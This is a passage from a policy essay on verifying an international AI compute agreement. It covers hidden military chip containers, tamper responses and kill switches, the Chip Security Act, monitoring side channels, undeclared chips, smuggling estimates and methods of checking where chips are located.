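States will be most reluctant to expose the chips that run their armed forces, so Harack and colleagues would leave only the development sites exposed and let the military run finished models in hidden shipping containers. Both sides inspect a container in a shared facility before its owner takes it to a secret location. The container then keeps sending monitoring data through the owner's network, which hides where it is. If it loses contact for more than a set number of seconds, the owner must return it for inspection.

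If development and military chips were in the same buildings, an attack could cripple a state's armed forces along with its research, so each side would have a reason to strike first. If the military chips were hidden, an attacker would face an opponent whose military systems still worked. A state that feared its rival's research could also wait, because it would know where to strike if the rival left the agreement.

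Harack and colleagues consider the containers highly speculative. A Verifier might locate one by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and observing exactly when the container's sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but perhaps not hard enough to satisfy a military. The containers must also be unable to train models together. Otherwise, a state that kept 5% of its stock in them could use those 50,000 chips to complete a forbidden run in 58 days.

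The argument also assumes that developing models can substantially change the balance of power, but using finished ones cannot. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control its use as well as its training. Hidden containers running such a model could help develop its successor, so the exposed sites would no longer be the only ones that mattered.

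Waiting is also safe only if a forbidden run takes longer than the decision to stop it. If a country keeps all its chips at home and has a lawful model nearly at the limit, the run takes seven hours, and a rival government that knows this may want to strike at the first sign that the country is leaving. If the model and 60% of the chips are held abroad, the rival has a week to decide.

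## What enforcement mechanisms do to the security of the hardware

A week to decide is of little use if whoever seizes a data center can run its chips. For example, a neutral country that hosted 60% of both states' chips could complete a forbidden run in 2.4 days. Harack and colleagues point out that if the parties find it politically intolerable for seized hardware to keep working, data centers might install mechanisms to disable it. These mechanisms would have to disable nearly all the chips, because the host could still finish a run within 90 days if more than about 32,000 of its 1.2 million chips kept working.

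Some manufacturers can already disable their machines remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, but found that someone had locked it remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

### How hardware can react to tampering

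Tamper-resistant hardware makes modification slower and more expensive, while tamper-evident hardware makes it hard to hide. For a register of chips that inspectors rarely check, Harack and colleagues mention a simple way to reveal tampering, using adhesive glitter and photographs. The glitter sets in a random pattern that is hard to copy, and the inspector compares it with an earlier photograph. Where there is a data link, the Verifier can also send each device a challenge every few seconds, like the ones used to renew licenses. A Prover must then finish altering the device between two challenges or have copied the key beforehand.

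Most tamper evidence doesn't affect the Prover's own security, so a Prover can offer a lot of it at little risk. But a host that has just expelled the inspectors doesn't care whether it leaves traces. The hardware needs a tamper response to protect against seizure, meaning an action it takes when its sensors detect an intrusion.

| Response | What it protects | What the captor still has | Can the owner undo it? |
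|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the encryption keys | Stored models and data | Chips that may still run other work | Only with backup keys |
| Lock the chips | The chips' computing power | Any unencrypted data on the disks | Yes |
| Wipe the memory | Models and data in that memory | Working chips | Only with copies elsewhere |
| Destroy the chips | Computing power and data on the chips | Scrap, and whatever is stored elsewhere | No |

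Erasing the encryption key is the quickest way to protect a model, because the key is only a few dozen bytes long and a 500-gigabyte model is unreadable without it. Banks have long kept their keys in security modules that erase them when sensors detect drilling or an unusual temperature. But erasing keys doesn't stop someone who seizes the chips from starting a new training run on them, so a neutral data center that hosts AI development would also need a way to lock the chips.

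### Locks on nuclear weapons

Harack and colleagues compare these mechanisms to permissive action links, the locks on many nuclear weapons that prevent unauthorized use. Members of the US Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to guard them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe. Early versions were combination locks, while later ones also shut themselves down after several wrong codes.

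The United States owned these weapons and held the codes, so the locks protected it against the countries where it kept them. An owner of chips in a neutral data center is in the same position, so it has good reason to want a lock. But if a state keeps its chips at home and a rival holds the code, even an identical lock works against the owner.

A Verifier who relies on a lock can't assume that the people guarding the hardware will keep it switched on, because even an owner who holds the code may dislike the lock. Military commanders worried that locks on nuclear weapons would stop a weapon they had orders to use. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes could not delay a launch, though the Air Force denied this.

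Pakistan's fear of a hidden off switch led to a compromise of sorts. According to a 2007 report in the New York Times, the United States spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but did not share its permissive action links. Pakistan says it developed its own code locks, so it evidently wanted the locks but not from the United States. States could likewise each build their own tamper response for chips. That would work against a thief or a treacherous host, because the owner and the Verifier both want the seized chips to fail, but not against an owner who leaves the agreement, since a state that designed the lock could easily have kept a way around it.

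### What the Verifier gains and has to test

Inspectors can track chips less closely if the chips stop working outside their declared location. Suppose a state with 1 million declared chips wants 10,000 working chips at a secret site, enough to complete a forbidden training run in 290 days. If the chips work anywhere, the state has to remove only 1% of its stock, and inspectors would have to check for about 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one in 20 removed chips can be made to work again, the state has to remove 200,000, and inspectors would have to check for only 14 to have the same chance.

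This calculation optimistically assumes that a state's chance of getting each removed chip working again is independent of the others. A state that found a general way around the mechanism could get nearly all of its removed chips working, and would again need to remove only 10,000. The parties should therefore keep the larger sample until the mechanism has withstood years of serious attempts to break it.

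The Verifier also has to know that the mechanism works. A response that the owner can undo is easier to verify, as well as less dangerous. Testing a reversible lock on 300 chips a month takes some of the Prover's computing time. If the response destroys the chip, the same tests destroy 3,600 chips a year, which at $30,000 each comes to $108 million. The parties would probably test fewer chips, and would then know less about the kind of mechanism they most need to be sure of.

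### Accidents and attacks

IBM warns owners of its cryptographic cards that cold during shipping can set off the tamper sensors and make a card permanently unusable. Losing one card is tolerable, but a false alarm that destroyed many AI chips would be much more expensive. If a state kept a million chips in 1,000 pods of 1,000, and each pod's sensors went off by mistake once every ten years, it would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each alarm locked a pod for two days while both sides examined it, the state would lose 4.8 million chip-hours a year, worth about $10 million to $14 million at 2025 rental prices. If each alarm destroyed the pod's chips, the state would lose $3 billion a year.

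Mistakes can also affect many machines at once. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a tamper response accepts software updates, a defective update could likewise stop the million chips at the same time.

An attacker might deliberately trigger a remote shutdown function built into AI chips. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat and used functions the company needed to run its network to overwrite memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. A rival that bombs data centers has to attack them one by one, but anyone who captured a remote shutdown function could stop every chip with a few commands, including those of a state that had complied. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms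 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that such attacks could do significant harm once essential services depend on AI.

A mechanism that reacts only to physical intrusion avoids some of this danger, because the attacker has to reach every enclosure. But the owner is still exposed to whoever designed the sensors.

### The dispute over kill switches

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had agreed weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Over the following weeks, Chinese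 authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, published that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hardware kill switch in any chip would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. He also argued that a phone's remote wipe function is not a precedent, because it is optional software that the user controls.

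Nvidia's assurance could not establish that the H20 has no kill switch. Confirming that would require inspecting the whole chip, and nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues add that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so China could take apart dozens of H20s, find no kill switch, and still not be certain about the next one.

Several earlier proposals for hardware controls include answers to parts of Reber's case. Harack and colleagues want rival states to develop the verification technology together or in public, with cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw. The prizes could rise with each consolidated version of the standard. The Clipper chip's encryption algorithm, by contrast, was secret. Petrie's off-switch has no shutdown command that a hacker with access to the chip could send, but a hacker who disables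 the license issuer can still stop every chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that enforcement mechanisms could also help manufacturers keep selling to third countries, because regulators would have less reason to extend export controls there if they could reliably locate chips and deactivate any found in a forbidden country. The paper concedes that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, and that careless designs could help governments spy on chip owners.

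Reber's argument is convincing against a switch that one government imposes on another's chips. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it wanted to sell in China. The argument is weaker against a mechanism that two states design together and each accept in exchange for the same restriction on the other. But openness doesn't remove the danger that an attacker will take over the control system, as happened with Viasat's modems. The H20 affair also suggests that a government can lose a rival's trust just by proposing such a mechanism. The Chinese regulator treated American lawmakers' proposal to track chips as grounds for suspicion.

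### American legislation on chip security

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Because the mechanism only has to detect diversion, a company could comply without giving any chip an off switch.

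Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that a customer who knows when a periodic audit is due can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Random or very short-notice visits would be better, for the same reason that surprise inspections help under the example agreement. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. The objection about audits seems right, though the text lets the Commerce Department choose a stricter mechanism.

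In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, it weakens the industry's case against tracking but not Reber's case against kill switches, which is based on their danger rather than their feasibility.

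By late 2026 the measure was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released on December 8 would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and push US allies to sell China less chip-making equipment. The House could vote on the bill that week. A former White House official told the reporters it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

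Beijing had denounced the plan to put these measures into the defense bill in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A later agreement could use tracking equipment that American law had already put into many chips. China would then want to replace or re-examine the equipment, because it would have had no part in the design and would know the equipment as a tool for enforcing export controls against China.

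### Monitoring as a way in

Hardware that can't stop a chip can still leak information about what the chip is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem under the INF Treaty, when American inspectors installed an X-ray machine outside a missile factory in Votkinsk to confirm that the missiles leaving it were of a permitted type. In March 1990 the Soviets let several missiles leave unscanned because they suspected that the machine could record more than the treaty allowed. The two sides had to agree on how to operate the machine before scanning could continue.

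A data center is harder to protect than a missile in a canister. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study that found that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They add that in early 2025 no civilian AI data center was believed to be that secure.

Monitoring a chip's power use can weaken its security, but releasing less data limits the damage. Someone who measures the power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip, even when it encrypts everything with confidential computing. If each reading has 16 bits, a pod of 1,000 chips could leak at most 16 million bits a second this way, and a 500-gigabyte model could in principle get out in 2.9 days. If the monitor released only one 16-bit average per minute for the whole pod, leaking the same model would take about 475,000 years. Averaging protects small secrets much less well, because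 a 256-bit encryption key could still leak in 16 minutes.

Average readings are enough to show that a pod is busy, but some monitors need detailed ones, including the laboratory monitor that reads a chip's supply current. In an agreement, this monitor would have to analyze its readings inside a sealed device that both sides had examined, and only the alarm should leave the device. Harack and colleagues propose handling sensor data in general this way, so that the parties analyze it with code they have both reviewed and neither side sees the raw readings.

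They also argue that a further check could be added to any route an attacker could use. Cameras, microphones, power meters and network equipment can each have their own cryptographic key and send separate evidence, so a Prover who tampers with a chip has to fool all of them at once. Gateways can be nested, so that data leaving a pod passes one checkpoint at the pod and another at the edge of the building. Securing these routes might even leave the data center more secure than it was without verification, but that depends on years of careful work, and an attacker needs only one route that the engineers missed. Small transmitters make a missed route more likely every year, since someone could carry one in or fly it in on a small drone.

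### Military chips in concealed places

Harack and colleagues distinguish a chip's physical location from what they call its logical location, because knowing where military chips are would help an attacker even if the chips' work stayed secret. A state could publicly take responsibility for a chip, and prove on demand that it still has the chip in an inspected enclosure, without saying where the enclosure is.

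The hidden shipping containers described earlier apply this idea. They are awkward to repair, because nobody may open one outside the shared facility where both sides inspected it. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a container of 500 chips would have about 46 faults a year. A restart would fix some of them. Without those fixes, about 9% of the chips would be dead by the container's yearly inspection, so the owner would have to install spares in advance or accept declining performance.

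A military container that locked itself whenever it lost contact with the Verifier would fail in the first hours of a war, when communications are likely to break down. An enemy could also disable a state's military AI by cutting cables. The rule that the owner must return a container that loses contact for inspection is safer. The hardware could still lock if someone opened it. Even with these precautions, a military might refuse to release detailed records of its computations. Aggregate figures could still reassure a rival somewhat, for example by showing that the containers were too poorly connected for a large training run.

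### How well current protections hold

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, tested more than 200 kinds of tamper-indicating seals. Practiced people could defeat them with simple tools, usually within minutes. Small changes to the seals and better training for inspectors often made the seals much harder to defeat. A seal on a data center cabinet is therefore weak evidence that the cabinet has stayed closed if an inspector only glances at it.

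Confidential computing has similar limits against someone who holds the machine. It relies on trusted execution environments, which Gloria Z (2026) describes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads, and signs a report of that fingerprint with a key unique to the chip. These measures don't hide the pattern in which the processor uses its memory, and they don't help if the approved software itself sends the data elsewhere. Gloria Z considers the hardware's resistance to auditing the biggest problem, although companies that sell private AI services have commercial reasons to work on several of the others.

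In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers, and showed that the attack could also undermine the confidential computing mode of Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design the protection in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Under an agreement, a host or an owner would have physical access every day, and a report forged with a stolen key could look valid.

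In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik successfully tested provable memory wiping on wireless sensors with a few kilobytes of working memory. The Verifier sent enough random data to fill the device, and the device had to return a short code that it could compute only if it had stored all of that data. The proof assumed that the device could get no outside help during the exchange. This result is weak evidence that the method would work on a pod of 1,000 H100s, which has about 80 terabytes of fast memory. To fill that memory in half an hour, random data would have to arrive at about 44 gigabytes per second, so the source would have to be on site and both sides would have to trust it. They would also have to rule out every other place where the pod could hide a model during the wipe.

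### How to judge a mechanism

Before accepting any of these mechanisms, a designer should establish who can trigger it and on what evidence, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much an error would cost. The table below gives the answers for the example agreement, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip and 2025 rental prices.

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it | Evidence | Reversible? | Cost of an error |
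|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal or camera that only reports | Nobody can stop a chip with it | Signs of an intrusion | Yes | An unnecessary inspection |
| Lock on an opened pod | Anyone who can reach the pod | A sensor reading | Yes, after a joint inspection | About $100,000 to $140,000 for two days |
| Erasing the keys to a finished model | Anyone who can reach the storage | A sensor reading | Only with a backup | $140 million to $210 million for a run at the limit |
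| Refusing licenses for the whole stock | The license issuer | A missing or failed report | Yes | $48 million to $72 million per day |
| Killswitch in a rival's hands | One government | Whatever that government accepts | No | $30 billion in chips |

The more a mistaken response would cost, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose there are 100 false alarms for every real attempt to open a pod. Under the rule for responding to uncertain evidence, a response is worthwhile only if stopping a real attempt is worth more than 100 times the cost of an error. Locking the pod meets this condition if stopping the attempt is worth about $14 million. Destroying the chips in the pod meets it only if stopping the attempt is worth $3 billion, which is hard to defend for 1,000 chips that would need eight years to complete a forbidden run.

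Whether locking every chip in a data center at once is reasonable depends on the place. If armed men enter a neutral data center that holds 1.2 million chips, locking them all is reasonable because the evidence is far better than a single sensor reading and the host could finish a run in 2.4 days, provided that the owners can unlock the chips later. This requires keeping the keys outside the host's territory.

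## Chips outside the agreement's controls

Locks, licenses and rulesets work only on the chips that have them. A state could run 10,000 AI chips in a secret warehouse without breaking a lock or requesting a license. Such undeclared, unmonitored chips make up a state's hidden capacity.

If a foolproof system covers 80% of the Prover's hardware, how concerned the Verifier should be depends on the political reasons for the agreement, according to Harack and colleagues. In the example agreement, if the controls reached only 800,000 of a state's million chips, the other 200,000 could complete a forbidden run in 14.5 days. Extending this breakout time to 90 days would require controls on about 97% of the chips.

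### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing power large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. The parties therefore have three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that the proposals concentrate on the first. They then asked how well each task could still be done as the compute needed for a violation falls.

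They expect the first task to remain manageable because inspectors can monitor each chip and, if doubts remain, cut the power to the whole building. They expect the second to remain manageable too, because so few companies can make advanced chips, their memory or the machines that produce them, and in the worst case the parties could halt production. The third task becomes harder with every reduction because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

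This ranking depends partly on what the study leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors have constant physical access to the chips, and they don't consider legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a government refused this access, the first task would fail even if the government had hidden no chips. But among parties that grant access, hidden chips are probably the weakest point, because inspectors can't monitor chips they haven't found.

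### How small a site the Verifier can find

One way to look for hidden chips is to trace ownership through records. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, as many as one party's whole stock in the example agreement.

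Inspectors also can't locate a chip just from knowing who owns it. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only about 15% of the chips, though Epoch looked only for big, visible sites.

Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about a census based on manufacturers' records. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and already keep records for export controls. They concede that a government could make companies falsify those records, so no census could prove that secret government data centers don't exist. The two views are compatible, because a census would find most of the chips that companies own for commercial reasons but would be much less reliable for chips that a government had deliberately kept out of the records.

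The other way to find these chips is to look for the buildings that house them. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, so it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of towers stands out in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with nothing unusual on the outside.

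Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites, because more sites use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. A site with 100 H100-equivalents is one of millions of medium-sized commercial electricity customers.

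Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, which used software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four misses are too few to establish the exact limit of detection, and intelligence agencies may well do better than open research. The figures for concealed sites are even less certain. Detection also depends on a site's power use and heat rather than directly on its computing capacity, so if newer chips do twice as much work per watt, a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents will be as hard to see as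 one with 10,000 is now.

Inspections can settle doubts about a particular building, but they can't replace the search for hidden chips. If a country hid 1,000 chips in one of 2,000 plausible buildings and inspectors chose at random, the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year would have a 1% chance of including that building. The Verifier needs leads from intelligence, sales records or whistleblowers to use its inspections well.

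### A lower cap makes hidden chips more dangerous

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the size of a training run. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the cap at 10^25, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets it at 10^24. The next table shows what these caps mean for a state with 10,000 hidden chips, assuming the other side has a 5% chance of discovering the site in each month of the run. The last column uses the deterrence condition to give the smallest penalty that would deter the run.

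| Cap in FLOP | Where it comes from | Time to reach the cap | Chance of discovery during the run | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 7.9 years | 99% | Less than 1% of the gain |
| 10^26 | Example agreement | 290 days | 39% | 1.6 times the gain |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 29 days | 5% | 20 times the gain |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 2.9 days | 0.5% | About 200 times the gain |

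With 100,000 hidden chips, or with a lawful model already trained to nine-tenths of the cap, every run takes a tenth of the time.

The 5% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A strict cap protects better against runs on chips the parties know about, because it stops them earlier, but worse against runs on chips they don't know about. People who want a cap of 10^24 fear that even quite small models are dangerous, so they have the most to lose from a hidden site and the least chance of finding it in time. They have to find the chips in the months or years before anyone uses them, because they can't rely on catching the run itself.

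Some proposals also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above 10^20. An H100's rated peak is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 is about the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and a state could hide a somewhat larger one with effort.

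Even if today's search methods are adequate for the initial cap, they won't be for long, because the parties have to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how fast this happens. If the compute required for a given capability fell to a third each year, a state in the example agreement that at first needed 32,000 hidden chips to break out within 90 days would need about 10,700 after one year and about 3,600 after two. In little more than a year, a site too small for satellites to find reliably would be large enough for a 90-day breakout.

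Aarne and Petrie are less worried by this trend. They argue that the same advances also help whoever has the most compute, so large lawful developers will stay ahead of small unlawful ones and can use their stronger models to defend against them. An agreement would then need to govern only the most advanced AI development at any given time. This argument fits an agreement that permits large training runs under supervision. Under a flat ban, a compliant state with a million chips is not allowed to train a better model than the violator's. It can only run more copies of a weaker model, which may or may not be enough to defend against the violator.

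The parties could also try to slow the progress that makes it necessary to lower the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten mention banning some kinds of research as a possibility, but nobody has worked out how much such bans would help. They would also be hard to verify, because a new algorithm is an idea, with no physical signs such as cooling towers for inspectors to look for.

### How enforcement changes the search

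Controls on production and transfers can limit the search to the chips that existed when the agreement began. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. The parties refuse by default to transfer chips to anyone outside the system, and factories that nobody can track must stop making AI chips.

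Suppose each state in the example agreement buys 300,000 new chips a year and 3% of them escape the controls. Each state's hidden stock would grow by 9,000 chips a year, and the Verifier would have to keep searching indefinitely. If the controls prevent this, the hidden stock can only shrink. At the failure rate Meta recorded, and without repairs, 10,000 hidden chips would fall to about 8,300 after two years. But algorithms may improve faster than chips fail. If the compute requirement falls by two-thirds each year, the remaining 8,300 chips could produce in 39 days what the original 10,000 would have needed 290 days to produce at the start.

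The controls must follow chips to the data center because checking the buyer's name is not enough. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If each chip had a third of an H100's computing power, together they would match almost 700,000 H100s, all from a manufacturer whose output was supposed to be easy to monitor. Under the tracking system, a front company would still have had to install the chips where inspectors could see them.

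A state might also build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today, because advanced factories are too large and complex. As the cap falls, simpler chips and smaller factories become enough, but they expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data center it supplies.

If every new chip stops working without a license, a thief gains little from stealing one, and the Verifier can worry less about what happens in warehouses and on ships. But a license requirement does not affect older chips built without a lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest recalling some of these after the census and adding guarantee processors to them, but a state will not send in the chips it is hiding.

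The problem is worse because licensing hardware is years away, and every chip sold until then can run without permission for as long as it lasts. A government that expects an agreement has time and reason to set some of these chips aside. Aarne and Petrie recommend registering even fairly weak data center chips, since a register is inexpensive and makes it easier to extend controls later. The same reasoning favors starting the register long before the licensing hardware is ready, perhaps even before there is an agreement.

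Heavy penalties have two opposite effects on hidden chips. Before the agreement begins, they give a state a reason to declare everything. But once it has hidden some chips, they give it a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30% and the penalty is four times the gain, G. Hiding is then worth

0.7 × G − 0.3 × 4G = −0.5G

on average, so a state that had made this mistake would gladly pay up to half of G to undo it. If the treaty imposes the full penalty of 4G on anyone who confesses, the state will go on hiding the chips. A much smaller penalty for voluntary disclosure would bring them out, as long as it isn't so small that states hide chips at first and confess only when discovery looks likely.

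States sometimes disclose hidden weapons late. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent. In late 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, the new government reported hundreds of artillery shells that Gaddafi's had withheld. International inspectors had visited the declared sites before then without finding the shells. The new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secret, and the convention's members didn't punish it for the disclosure.

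Some hidden chips may belong to a private company that has deceived its own government. If other states punish the government whenever such chips are found, the government has a reason not to look for them. The agreement should therefore treat a government that finds and reports hidden chips much better than one whose hidden chips the Verifier discovers.

### Chips reported lost

Some chips will go missing through truck crashes, thefts and wrongly entered serial numbers, even if every party to the agreement is honest. A false report of a loss looks the same as a true one, so falsely reporting a loss is a convenient way to move chips outside the agreement's controls.

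Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with plutonium. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, roughly 3% of what it had separated in about 25 years. Officials blamed measurement errors and plutonium left in waste, and later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Few people suspected Japan of diverting the material, but inspectors could not have ruled it out from the accounts alone.

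The chip trade already has a large unexplained gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has publicly proved where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of those 50,000 chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which would be enough to complete a run forbidden by the example agreement in 26 days.

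If a state loses track of 0.5% of its million chips each year, 10,000 will be missing after two years and 35,000 after seven, enough to break out in less than 90 days. Its rival can then no longer rule out a secret data center, even though the state has done nothing wrong. More inspections of the remaining chips won't remove that doubt, because it is about the missing ones.

Under a licensing system, the issuer can refuse to renew the license of any chip that its owner reports lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest doing the same for chips found away from their registered location. An unlicensed chip is useless to whoever holds it, including a state that falsely reported it lost. The Verifier therefore has to check that nobody issues another license for that serial number, but not whether the owner told the truth.

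Owners are also more willing to report a missing chip if the report only cancels a license, because they lose nothing by reporting it the same day. If each report led to an intrusive investigation, a data center manager might be tempted to keep listing the chip as present.

Refusing to license missing chips restores confidence only if each license works on just one chip, since a "lost" chip could otherwise use another's license. The lock must also withstand years of tampering in a private workshop. If a state could unlock one in 20 of its 35,000 missing chips, it would have 1,750 working ones, and a forbidden training run would take four and a half years. If it found a method that worked on all of them, it could use all 35,000 while other states wrongly believed they were locked.

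The parties can only count older chips that have no lock. They could agree that a state whose unexplained losses pass a fixed number, such as 10,000 chips, must accept more challenge inspections. That seems fairer than treating every loss as a violation, and it still keeps doubt about the missing chips from growing without limit.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so their combined computing power equaled that of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total.

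Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many vendors sell smuggled chips in China and how many chips each one sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The similarity of the results is mildly reassuring, but both methods rely on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about 25% of diverted compute, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

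Smugglers have used several routes to move chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asia. Having so much of the trail in documents would help a Verifier, though a government hiding chips from a treaty partner would presumably publish less.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on chips, has no idea which exported chips it should investigate first. Officials have hidden trackers in some shipments that they thought likely to go to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

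### Checking where a chip is

In October 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of better methods by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explains the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study compares five kinds of location verification: inspectors visiting the chips, owners mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and technical geolocation. Geolocation methods include satellite positioning, clues from the networks a chip is connected to, and timed signals called pings.

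Under the study's criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and pings currently meet all four, and every other method falls short on security.

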